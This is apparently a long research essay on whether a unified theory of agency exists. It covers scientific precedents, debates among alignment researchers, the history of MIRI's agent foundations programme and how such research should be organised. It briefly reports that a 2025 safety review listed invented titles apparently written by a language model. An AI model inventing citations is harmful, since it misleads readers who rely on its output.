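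He also proved that a noisy line has a maximum rate, and that at any rate below it a good enough code can make errors as rare as one likes. A line that flips 11 per cent of its digits at random can still carry half a bit per digit. This was far from obvious, because repeating each digit makes errors rarer only by slowing transmission more and more.

In a dialogue with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who studies the history of science, about how fields acquire a shared framework, Altair says that everyone read Shannon's paper and was immediately less confused, although Shannon was not trying to predict any phenomenon. This account leaves out how engineers could check the theory. Its limits apply to every real device, so a modem that beat them would have shown that the theory didn't describe real telephone lines. The precedent is less encouraging about how soon a theory leads to practical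 results, because Shannon proved that good codes exist without giving a practical one, and engineers first came close to his limit in the 1990s.

### Engines and reactors

In thermodynamics the machines came first. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of such engines in 1824. Carnot imagined an ideal engine with no friction that could also run backwards, using work to return heat to the boiler. If another engine got more work out of the same heat, part of that work could drive Carnot's engine in reverse and put all the heat back. The rest would be free, and the cycle could go on for ever. Carnot took this to be impossible, so no engine can beat the ideal one, whatever it is made of. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

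$$1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 450 degrees and surroundings at 300, the limit is one third.

Carnot's argument was pure thought, but it relied on the false belief that heat is a fluid that cannot be created or destroyed. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s showed that work turns into heat, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson then rebuilt the theory. Carnot's version had already passed a test by then. In 1849 Thomson's brother James used it to predict that pressure slightly lowers the freezing point of water, and William measured the effect the following year.

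Carnot's engine is the best precedent for a theory like AIXI, since nobody can build it either and it still sets a limit for every engine people can build. It also suggests that now is a good time to look for a theory of agency, because companies already use AI agents widely, much as mine owners used engines before Carnot. But engineers could learn from boilers that burst, whereas Altair wants a theory of agency that works the first time.

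His example is the nuclear physicists who got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. But they had done many experiments beforehand. Enrico Fermi's team built a series of uranium and graphite piles too small to sustain a reaction before building the one that did in 1942. Nuclear physicists also made mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would play no part. They knew the laws of nuclear physics well and still missed a reaction, just as a circuit designer might not think of radio.

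Altair also mentions cosmology, where nobody can experiment on the object of study. But cosmologists can observe it, and they rely on laws that other physicists have tested on Earth.

### Chaos theory

Altair and Van Nostrand chose to study chaos theory partly because it is unfinished. Once a framework is accepted, the connections it draws seem obvious, and it is hard to see how anyone found them. Van Nostrand says the risk is that chaos may turn out not to be a real category. That risk makes chaos theory a fairer test than the work of Turing or Shannon, although it is still a famous case.

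In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz was running a computer simulation of the weather when he noticed by accident that tiny changes in the starting values led to completely different results. He then cut a model of rising and sinking air down to three equations that still behaved this way, so that people could see how a system with no randomness could be so hard to predict.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. An error of 0.1 degrees today becomes 3.2 degrees in ten days. Instruments ten times as accurate would delay reaching 3.2 degrees by only six or seven days, and another tenfold improvement would add another six or seven. Better measurement alone will therefore never give a forecast for a particular day next year.

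In *Quick look*, Van Nostrand and Altair (2024) checked whether chaos theory had been useful. Weather forecasting was the clearest success. Forecasters used to run their best model on their best measurements, and now they run many slightly different versions and report how often each outcome occurs. But some scientists had proposed this before Lorenz's discovery, and the main national agencies adopted it only in the early 1990s, when computers were fast enough. Altair couldn't tell how much of the change depended on the mathematics of chaos. Fractals, a related subject, helped engineers design mobile phone antennas. Several other well-known applications were unsuccessful. Altair found no serious use in cryptography, and Van Nostrand found that a measure of irregularity invented for monitoring babies' heartbeats had never succeeded commercially. Both report repeatedly changing their minds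 about the theory's importance.

Van Nostrand described another use of chaos theory in *Applications of Chaos* (2024). Identifying a system as chaotic rules out many tools, which saves people from wasting money on them and helps them explain to a manager why something can't be done. A theory of agency might be useful in the same way even if it predicted little. For example, it might show that no test of a certain kind can reveal an agent's goals.

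### The theories nobody remembers

The commenter who had challenged Altair over experiments wrote the longest criticism of his essay, much of it about his choice of precedents. The commenter argues that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people tell stories only about the part that does. The commenter also considers simplicity a poor guide, because for every short set of rules that fits the world, countless equally short sets do not.

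The commenter quotes an older exchange about two imaginary groups of early astronomers. One group is sure that planets follow a simple curve and guesses circles, while the other thinks nature is too messy for any formula. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors find the answer. Ngo replied at the time that this approach works for planets, but that people who want to know what makes a start-up succeed do better by trying things. Otherwise, he said, they might spend years on elegant equations built on unjustified simplifications. He has since changed his mind, and now thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

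Computation may also have been unusually easy to formalise. Other intuitive notions, such as consciousness or the right way to do philosophy, still have no neat theory that everyone accepts. Mateusz Bagiński, who was otherwise largely persuaded by Altair, suggested that agency might belong with complex systems, where people often have to notice a pattern before they can explain it. His example is Kleiber's law. In the 1930s Max Kleiber found that an animal's energy use rises with the three-quarter power of its mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses only 8 times the energy. In the 1990s Geoffrey West and colleagues derived the law from the geometry of networks such as blood vessels. Probably no one would have looked for that derivation without Kleiber's measurements.

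A commenter called aysja replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and nobody concludes that experiments are useless. The commenter thinks that the value of the successes is what matters, and that philosophical and mathematical ideas account for a very large share of scientific progress. Examples include Einstein's thought experiments, Galileo's idea of velocity at an instant, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes are made of an "aperiodic crystal", an orderly structure that doesn't simply repeat.

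The arithmetic behind this reply is sound. If one theory in 1,000 succeeds and is worth 5,000 units, while one experiment in 10 succeeds and is worth 20, the average theory is worth 5 and the average experiment 2. But nobody knows the real figures, and it is hard to say how much of the value comes from the thinking. The first commenter answered that scientists had used observations to correct aysja's examples or to choose between them and their rivals, which is broadly right for those from physics and biology. Schrödinger's idea was good, but it took laboratory work to show that the molecule was DNA.

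The precedents support Altair's claim that thinking can produce an exact definition or a universal limit that no amount of data would have supplied. They give much less support to the idea that a theory can go long without outside checks. Carnot's theory needed correcting within a generation. Turing's is the exception, but he was defining a human activity that mathematicians already agreed on.

### Ngo and Wyeth on whether a unified theory exists

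Even a high success rate for theories in general would not show that there is a theory of agency to find. In February 2026, Ngo and Wyeth argued about this in the discussion of Wyeth's *We are confused about agency*. Wyeth is 65 per cent confident that the title, a common slogan, is wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory all describe agents, and they share powerful concepts such as probability. Wyeth thinks these fields probably already contain most of the concepts people need, but few people know enough of the fields to see how they connect.

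Ngo replied that people who use the slogan don't mean that the field lacks a framework. It has expected utility maximisation, and the anomalies in that framework are clues that a much better one remains to be found. He asked readers to imagine physicists before Einstein who admitted to being confused about space and time. A critic could have pointed out that many equations using space and time made accurate predictions, and told the physicists to concentrate on whichever confusions affected their practical problems, but that would have been bad advice.

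Wyeth answered that flaws in expected utility need not point to one better theory. Bounded agents may call for different models of different aspects of agency, with some general principles and some connections between the models, but without the models ever merging into one. Wyeth also disputed the Einstein example, arguing that Einstein had started from a definite problem, that light has the same speed for all observers in steady motion, and that outside physics one elegant theory rarely replaces another. Ngo then agreed that his argument depended on a clean theory of bounded agents existing, and that this was their real disagreement.

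The history of astronomy illustrates why anomalies alone can't show whether a theory needs replacing. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury was straying too, so in 1859 he proposed another unknown planet. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. The two anomalies looked alike, but only Mercury's required a new framework. Logical induction seems closer to the Neptune case, because it dealt with uncertainty about mathematics by changing the account of belief and left the account of choice alone.

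Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, objected to Wyeth's other argument, from existing knowledge. Biologists before Darwin also had a large literature and many useful concepts, but they lacked the central idea. Wyeth replied that Jean-Baptiste Lamarck already had a partly right account of how species adapt, and that biology could have wrongly looked finished only briefly, because Lamarck and Darwin were contemporaries. But they were barely contemporaries, since Lamarck published his main account in 1809, the year Darwin was born, and *On the Origin of Species* appeared fifty years later. Benson-Tilsen argued more broadly that every big advance makes the subject look understood. A biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about the networks in which genes switch one another on and off.

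The two sides may be closer than they sound. Wyeth thinks one could already assemble an account that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain life, or perhaps a little worse. Many people would call that a unified theory, but it may not be enough for safety. One participant wanted the kind of understanding that lets a nuclear engineer calculate a plant's output and radiation before it is built and prepare for the ways it might fail. Evolutionary theory doesn't give anyone that sort of control over an organism. Wyeth proposes studying the particular confusions that matter for safety, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can do so without understanding minds in general much better.

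### The comparison with continental philosophy

If a unified theory exists, people need some way to recognise it. Van Nostrand's test is whether it gives a single answer to problems people had thought were separate, as Newton's theory did for a falling apple and the Moon. Altair expects something less formal, in which someone publishes a framework and everyone who reads it agrees it is right. He concedes that people can feel less confused even when their beliefs make no sense.

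*agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, from June 2026, is about that danger. Its writer had studied a lot of French philosophy at college, took up alignment research in the year before the essay, and had the uncanny feeling of being back in class. The essay credits Sigmund Freud with moving psychology in the right direction by developing a theory of the unconscious, although later research did not support many of his specific claims. Jacques Lacan then built on Freud, adding symbols and equations for the relations between the self, language and desire. The essay calls such theories built on theories "castles in the sky". Students enjoyed working out Lacan's equations and felt clever when they succeeded, but his theory had little predictive power.

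The example from alignment is Andrew Critch's work on boundaries. Critch starts with everyday cases, such as an employee who keeps work out of private life, and later defines a boundary as an approximate version of the Markov blanket used in active inference. The writer likes the idea but worries that the mathematics is more precise than the metaphor justifies.

Some readers thought the essay contradicted itself by calling the field both too loose and too fond of formal rigour. The two criticisms are compatible, because a formula can have badly defined terms. A better objection was that the essay names few targets, and that researchers such as Kosoy and Wentworth don't write this way. The writer replied that the essay was not meant to argue against agent foundations as such, and asked researchers to state their assumptions, ideally as axioms.

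The comparison with Lacan fits some of the field's informal arguments but not its theorems. Hutter wrongly thought that AIXI was limit-computable, and he and Leike later proved exactly what was true instead. Nobody can correct Lacan's algebra this way, because nothing definite follows from it. But a theorem can be correct and still describe nothing that exists, because a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Freud is the more useful warning, since he found something real and was still wrong about many of the details. A theory of agency with a record like his would be worth having, but trusting a powerful machine because of it would be reckless.

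### Evidence that could separate these views

Turing's case suggests looking first for definitions that people reach from different starting points and that turn out to be equivalent. Agent foundations has some partial examples. Expected utility maximisation is a special case of active inference, and the agreement between natural latents follows from Eisenstat's theorem on condensation. Definitions of "agent" itself have not converged in this way. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one person listed about twenty things and asked which were agents. Another answered that a nematode worm and Amazon are agents, evolution isn't, a thermostat is at most a very weak one, and calling the United Kingdom an agent is only sometimes useful. Someone else asked whether a theory could rule out that physics itself is an agent, since the laws of motion can be written as a rule for minimising a quantity called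 action. It would be strong evidence against Wyeth's view if independent definitions agreed on such hard cases, but the view would look right if each definition needed its own list of exceptions.

For a second comparison, researchers could fit one general theory to some kinds of agent, such as language models and ant colonies, and test its predictions on others, such as companies. If a short theory predicted the new cases as well as models made specially for them, that would support Ngo's view. Wyeth should expect the specialized models to predict much better.

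A historian could address the selection problem by listing the notions that mathematicians and philosophers were trying to define in, say, 1930, before anyone knew which attempts would work, and counting how many now have a definition that nearly everyone accepts. The list would include computation, causation, meaning and life. The count would replace a handful of favourite stories with a success rate, though it would not settle whether agency can be given such a definition.

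The most decisive evidence against a unified theory would be a proof that there can't be one. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* is modeled on Immanuel Kant's argument that there are only three ways to prove the existence of God and that none of them works. It argues that people who give up on agent foundations haven't shown that the task is impossible, and that trying to prove this would either succeed or point to directions nobody has tried. Wyeth's intuition from theoretical computer science is that there should be no elegant and complete theory of bounded rationality, and a theorem to that effect would change the debate. An impossibility proof settled the Entscheidungsproblem in mathematics. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote in 1928 that they expected a solution, and they cut the sentence from their next edition after Church and Turing proved that there was none.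 But that proof needed an exact definition of a method, and nobody has yet defined exactly what a theory of agency would have to do.

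## What the programme's record since 2013 shows

No one has proved that a theory of agency can or can't be found, so the most direct evidence on whether people can find one is what happened when they tried. The longest organised attempt was MIRI's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. According to MIRI's own history (2024), Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with human survival, and made agent foundations a main focus in 2013.

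### An outside estimate from 2017

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assessed the part of the agenda that MIRI called "highly reliable agent designs", which consists of world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this work, but settled for a simple one. They argued that developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, and that in a powerful system even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

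Dewey agreed with much of this, including that AIXI and similar models are unsatisfying, but he put the chance that the research would apply to real systems at about 25 per cent. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. He also expected advanced AI, especially if it came soon, to resemble the machine learning of the time, which is very hard to relate to axioms.

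The lack of support among AI researchers also counted against it. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. Some found the work novel and impressive, but the reviews suggested it had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unfamiliar style had put the reviewers off. He thought this style explained why few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a significant advance. But the reviewers had described the papers' aims accurately, so he gave their opinions considerable weight.

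Given these doubts, he thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he thought it would be better to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could make a disastrous decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. He was about 75 per cent confident that other research, especially this kind, was more promising.

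Dewey still wanted someone to do the work. He respected MIRI's researchers and thought it would be a mistake to put the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was at only 1 per cent. Other funders were also unlikely to step in. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing the idea, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 while stating strong reservations. In October 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction.

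Nate Soares replied for MIRI that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of basic theory that engineers rely on. To show how an early mistake can persist, he cited the programming language C. Its designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice still causes security holes.

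Dewey's forecast about the technology has held up well. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained largely on human writing and judgements. His view of how far such training can be trusted, which led him to halve his estimate, is less clearly right.

### Four arguments for the same research

Dewey had trouble pinning down the case partly because there were several. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. The most modest is that the research helps people understand something about how AI can fail, whether or not other research would help more. The second, "deconfusion", is that people who think more clearly about agency will be better at avoiding, noticing and fixing problems, even without an exact theory. The third is that an exact theory would let people build at least one safe agent from scratch. The most ambitious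 is that an exact theory would let them predict roughly what any agent will do, including one that somebody else trained by methods nobody understands.

MIRI's researchers mostly argued for deconfusion. Rice and Manheim found none of them arguing for the most ambitious version, although critics sometimes seemed to attribute it to them. Wentworth does argue for it, and compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. Quantum mechanics in principle determines how a gas behaves, but without statistical mechanics nobody could calculate much of interest about it. Demski, one of the programme's main researchers, wrote in 2018 that he didn't believe there was a true rationality or a true decision theory out in the world. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and because safety research seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused.

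Each argument has critics. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects theories of agency to remain too imprecise to support several further layers of reasoning, as physics does for engineers. This counts against an exact theory, and also against deconfusion if there are many steps between a clearer concept and a safe machine. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reflective oracles, suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, worries that the work could speed up AI development, and has given this as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

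In Rice and Manheim's account, agent foundations deserves top priority if alignment is a real problem, machine-learning research is unlikely to solve it, and at least one of the three stronger arguments is right. If someone gives these conditions independent chances of 80, 50 and 30 per cent, the chance that all of them hold is 12 per cent, close to Dewey's figure. If the same person became certain that machine-learning research would fail, the result would double to 24 per cent without any change in their opinion of agent foundations. Dewey suspected that much of his disagreement with MIRI came from different views of machine-learning research.

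### Undisclosed research, 2017 to 2020

By the time Dewey published his assessment, MIRI was moving its main effort elsewhere. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described a search for new foundations for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent and easy to direct. They were meant as an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small corrections. The researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. MIRI also continued its work on embedded agency.

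MIRI also decided not to publish most new results unless it had a specific reason to. One worry was that a good theory of alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance whether such a theory would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors and doesn't speed up any calculation, so publishing it could not accelerate AI, but probability theory was central to the invention of modern machine learning.

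His other main reason was that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish. He expected substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would get less scientific feedback and find it harder to attract staff and donors, but he predicted that on balance secrecy would significantly speed up the research. Recruitment was already slow. MIRI had set a goal of ten new research staff for 2018 and 2019, and near the end of 2018 it had a net gain of two.

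Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares reported that the undisclosed project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Progress was too slow given how soon they thought powerful AI might arrive, but many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory.

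This verdict concerned the project begun in 2017, not the 2014 agenda. The same report named infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, both part of agent foundations, as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year. In Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the situation. Because the failed project was secret, outsiders cannot judge which of Soares's three explanations is right, so its failure is poor evidence about whether a theory of agency exists.

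MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in their plan and were no more hopeful about anyone else's. Money was not the immediate problem. In 2020, MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy.

### The end of MIRI's team

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In a late 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was nine years until human-level AI. After the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

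Soares and Yudkowsky went further, and thought that people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to enhance human minds. One colleague disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce safety standards.

MIRI had promised in its January announcement to expand the research team. But at the end of June the agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant, left to work independently. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes", though it called some of the team's work stellar. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided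 against both.

One reader of the newsletter was puzzled that an organisation campaigning for a pause in AI development would stop supporting the research that the pause would make time for, since a pause is useful only if people use the extra time. A MIRI employee answered that the leaders were glad the work existed but lacked enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep paying for it. The official reason was that the research would take too long, and MIRI did not publish any claim that a theory of agency cannot be found. But the employee's answer suggests that the leaders' doubts went somewhat beyond the deadline.

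Demski was among those who lost their jobs. In August 2024, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he reported that he had been out of work for more than a month and had no grant, and he asked readers for monthly donations. He said that highly secretive work had left him feeling burned out. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but he never knew what. He thought that the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research significantly, the opposite of what Soares predicted in 2018. This is one researcher's impression, without a comparison group. He planned to do more of his work in public.

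In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called the agent foundations team a success and said the later research push had produced essentially nothing. If that is right, MIRI got more from its published agent foundations research than from the work that replaced it.

### Where the work is done in 2026

Since the team left MIRI, several small organisations and independent researchers have carried on the work. Dovetail has a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research. Kosoy leads CORAL, which pursues the learning-theoretic agenda. Iliad runs conferences and fellowships for people who apply mathematics to alignment. Principles of Intelligence, formerly called PIBBSS, also runs fellowships and legally hosts other projects.

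One of those projects is AIXI Labs, which opened in July 2026. Its core team is Cole Wyeth (director), Marcus Hutter (research director) and Aram Ebtekar (researcher). It has advertised a full-time post at £120,000 to £160,000 a year. Its grants come from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Wyeth also has funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

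The group wants to express dangers and safety measures as variants of AIXI, and then test them on agents built from language models. It hopes either to strengthen the scientific case for a pause or to find methods that AI companies will adopt. This plan addresses Dewey's complaint that nobody had used a theory like AIXI on a real system. The group publishes openly because it thinks powerful AI will probably arrive too soon for the group's results to speed up its development much. In 2018, MIRI had been unwilling to rely on that assumption.

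AIXI Labs believes that agents trained by reward to act over long periods become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but acknowledges that it needs to make this claim more rigorous. A commenter on the announcement accepted that one can define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but doubted that the systems companies build will follow it. AIXI tries to maximise reward, whereas developers use reward to signal what they want and drop training methods that fail to convey it. The commenter thought this pressure would keep shaping AI systems as they improve. This is a strong objection because, if it is right, the group is studying a kind of machine that nobody will make.

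Wyeth has moved away from the kind of research that MIRI gave up. He is increasingly convinced that superintelligence may come quite soon, partly because his earlier view of the limits of language models led to wrong predictions. So he is turning from curiosity-driven agent foundations to more direct work on safety.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, published in December 2025, is the nearest thing to a census, though it is useful for finding groups and not for counting them. It is the third in an annual series and covers all of technical AI safety, not just agent foundations. It has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before and 200 the year before that. Its compilers credit the rise to both a larger field and a more thorough search, so the increase doesn't measure the field's growth. They spent about two hours on each entry and do not collect funding figures. One organisation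 complained that its entry listed invented titles, apparently written by a language model.

### What became of the problems of 2014

The six topics that Soares and Fallenstein listed have fared very differently.

| Topic | Main progress | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Logical induction | A method fast enough to use |
| Realistic world-models | Reflective oracles, infra-Bayesianism, natural latents | A limited agent that can model a world containing itself |
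| Decision theory | Functional decision theory, cooperation by proof | An account of what would follow from an action the agent won't take |
| Vingean reflection | Logical inductors' trust in their own later beliefs | Grounds for trusting a more capable successor |
| Error tolerance | Methods that make an agent indifferent to its off switch | An agent that accepts correction in general |
| Value specification | Training on human examples and judgements, mostly by other groups | Goals that stay right in unfamiliar situations |

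Logical uncertainty is the only one of the programme's problems that researchers have solved in principle. Soares valued logical induction because it left people less confused about the subject, and he readily conceded that machine-learning researchers don't use it.

Decision theory is partly solved. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The theory still lacks a rule for what counts as a copy of the procedure, but MIRI's work on cooperation by proof avoids that question in one case. In this work, a program reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, two such programs cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways, and neither can be exploited by a program that always defects. But the method works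 only when the programs can read each other's code, and the five-and-ten problem remains unsolved.

Progress on Vingean reflection is harder to establish. In 2018 Soares wrote that he had come across a solution to the original version of the problem, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". In 2024 Demski still described the broader problem as his main research programme.

Other AI researchers were most interested in error tolerance and value specification, on which MIRI did comparatively little work. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) develops Armstrong's idea of indifference into a safety layer with a mathematical proof. People can use an input terminal to make the agent switch itself off. The agent remains completely certain of its goals, and the paper compares its attitude to bureaucratic blindness rather than humility. The paper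 calls the research agenda of *Embedded Agency* highly speculative because it tries to make the risks manageable by first making breakthroughs on very old puzzles about self-reference. The safety layer is evidence that people can make progress on a narrow safety problem without solving those puzzles, though it falls well short of general corrigibility.

Whether this is a good record depends on which of the four arguments one started from. The programme has done respectably at deconfusion, with one clear success and several useful frameworks. It has so far failed as a route to building a safe agent from the ground up, since nobody is close to building one. It has done no better at predicting arbitrary agents. The experiments on belief states in neural networks are a step towards such predictions, but they came from computational mechanics and drew little on the 2014 agenda.

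The field's failure to find a theory so far should lower confidence that one exists, but by how much depends on how likely such a small effort was to succeed. Suppose someone started out 50 per cent confident that people could find a theory, and thought that if so, the field had a 10 per cent chance of finding it by now. Their confidence should then fall only to 47 per cent. If they had given the field a 40 per cent chance, their confidence should fall to 38 per cent.

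The lower figure for the field's chances seems more realistic. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, or at most $38.5 million in total, and that paid for everything it did. The problems of 2014 were its main research focus for only about four years before the undisclosed project replaced them. But defenders can't rely entirely on the field's small size. In 2018 Soares argued that conceptual breakthroughs regularly come from small communities thinking in the right way, citing Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell. If such theories do arise that way, a small group's failure is stronger evidence against the field's chances than its budget suggests.

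The record is stronger evidence about whether people can find the theory in time. Soares and Yudkowsky had good reason to want the programme to succeed, but they stopped supporting it because it was too slow. Wyeth, who still believes in the mathematics, is changing direction for much the same reason. One supporter who opposed MIRI's decision hoped that AI systems could soon do much of the research, and wanted human researchers to have the problems ready for them. If they could, the pace of the past decade would be a poor guide to the next few years.

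## Open-ended research environment or scoped directions

People who still hope for a theory of agency disagree about how to organise the search. In an open-ended environment, researchers choose their own questions, change them when they see fit, and don't have to produce a particular result. In a scoped direction, someone states a problem and sets a test of success before the work starts. MIRI named specific problems in its 2014 agenda but mostly couldn't say what would count as solving them, so the agenda fell somewhere in between.

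### Reasons to leave the questions open

The commenter aysja thinks the field needs more people who puzzle about agency and fewer who work backwards from a goal in alignment. Nobody yet knows what the basic concepts are, so anyone who sets a goal now has to state it in concepts that may be wrong. A shared list of problems also makes people think alike, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. aysja suspects that there are still empirical surprises to find about agency, and that researchers will miss them if they decide beforehand where to look. Shannon, Darwin and Faraday all explored out of curiosity before they had a theory. aysja would set narrow problems only once the field has more of a foundation.

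Altair reaches a similar view, although he doesn't think basic facts are missing. He compares agent foundations with climate science. Most people become climate scientists to limit the harm from climate change, but day to day they study how the climate works, and it would be odd for a climate journal to reject a paper for having no clear bearing on that harm. Similarly, Altair would have researchers ask how stable goals are, how easily someone can redirect them, and whether a system can optimise strongly within limits. He leaves the question of what humans want, and how to get a machine to want it, to a neighbouring field. He thinks researchers should occasionally check that answering their current question would still help.

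The comparison with climate science is slightly too favorable to agent foundations. Climate scientists agree on what the climate is, and they can use temperature measurements to find out when their curiosity has led them astray. A researcher with a bad idea about agency may pursue it for years before finding any evidence against it.

Ngo advises following the clearest anomalies, the cases where the accepted theory gives a bad answer, even if they have no obvious bearing on safety. This allows less freedom than aysja wants, since the anomaly determines the question. It also gives researchers a way to find out that a new theory is wrong, because the theory has to explain the anomaly. But people have to judge which anomalies are clear, and similar ones can have different causes. The orbits of Uranus and Mercury both deviated from Newtonian predictions, but only Mercury's required a new theory,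 since the gravity of a then-undiscovered planet, Neptune, explained Uranus's.

### Reasons to state the problem first

Thomas Kwa, who works on AI safety, objects to discussing research environments without discussing the research itself. He sees the search for entirely new people to start entirely new agendas as a kind of helplessness that the field's situation doesn't justify, and asks how anyone can be interested in agent foundations without a view on which of its problems are interesting. He thinks a paradigm forms when researchers with different viewpoints come to share a sense of which problems are important, try many approaches, and find one that solves many of those problems.

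So Kwa would begin with a list of problems. His includes finding a sound notion of a goal with limited scope, building a model of agents that keeps the good properties of logical inductors and adds others, and studying how capable and correctable agents with incomplete preferences can be. Researchers would then ask which techniques had shown promise on these problems, and whether a framework such as infra-Bayesianism solves enough of them to justify its complexity. Kwa guesses that probably no framework does.

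Turing's case supports Kwa more than aysja, since Turing defined computation to answer a question that others had already stated. But Kwa's and aysja's positions are closer than they sound. Kwa says nobody can yet write down exact requirements for a limited goal, so he is asking people to name their problems without specifying a test for each one. Someone exploring agency in aysja's way could do that without giving up much freedom.

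Wyeth also wants researchers to pick the confusions that matter for safety. He thinks someone who needs to know what trust is shouldn't set out to learn what a mind is. There is a good reason for this view in computer science. No method can check whether an arbitrary program does what it should, yet people can write particular programs and prove them correct. Likewise, people might be able to build one trustworthy agent without a theory that covers every agent. Wyeth accepts curiosity as a day-to-day guide but thinks researchers often use it to excuse work that won't help. He makes exceptions for Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel, who work directly on the general confusion and, in his opinion, are very good at it.

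Benson-Tilsen objects that a mind able to change itself may throw away whatever part the researchers understood. If they explain trust in terms of some component of an AI and the AI later replaces that component, their explanation no longer covers the system they have to deal with. He argues that knowing which parts will last requires understanding minds in general. This is a serious problem for narrow work on a particular mechanism. But the question of which features of an agent survive when it rewrites itself is also fairly narrow, and close to what Soares and Fallenstein called Vingean reflection. The objection is therefore more a reason to change which problem comes first than a reason not to choose one.

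### Many narrow bets

A field can be both open and scoped by letting each researcher work on something narrow while making sure they don't all work on the same thing. Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott settled on roughly this approach in a 2023 dialogue about how to strengthen the field. That dialogue provoked Kwa's complaint and the replies from aysja and Altair.

Ammann, a co-founder of the fellowship programme PIBBSS, points out that every theory leaves out detail, and that nobody knows beforehand which details of agency are safe to omit. Researchers whose approaches omit different things can correct each other, as long as they talk. She therefore wants a wide range of methods and a fairly narrow set of guiding questions.

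Gietelink Oldenziel thinks that much of science advances through "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over a long time. Outsiders can seldom tell what such a group has achieved, since it may have solved three parts of a problem but be stuck on the fourth, with no results to show. He also thinks that at least 90 to 95 per cent of academic science is irrelevant or otherwise bad, and concludes that funders should act like venture capitalists and back many very specific projects.

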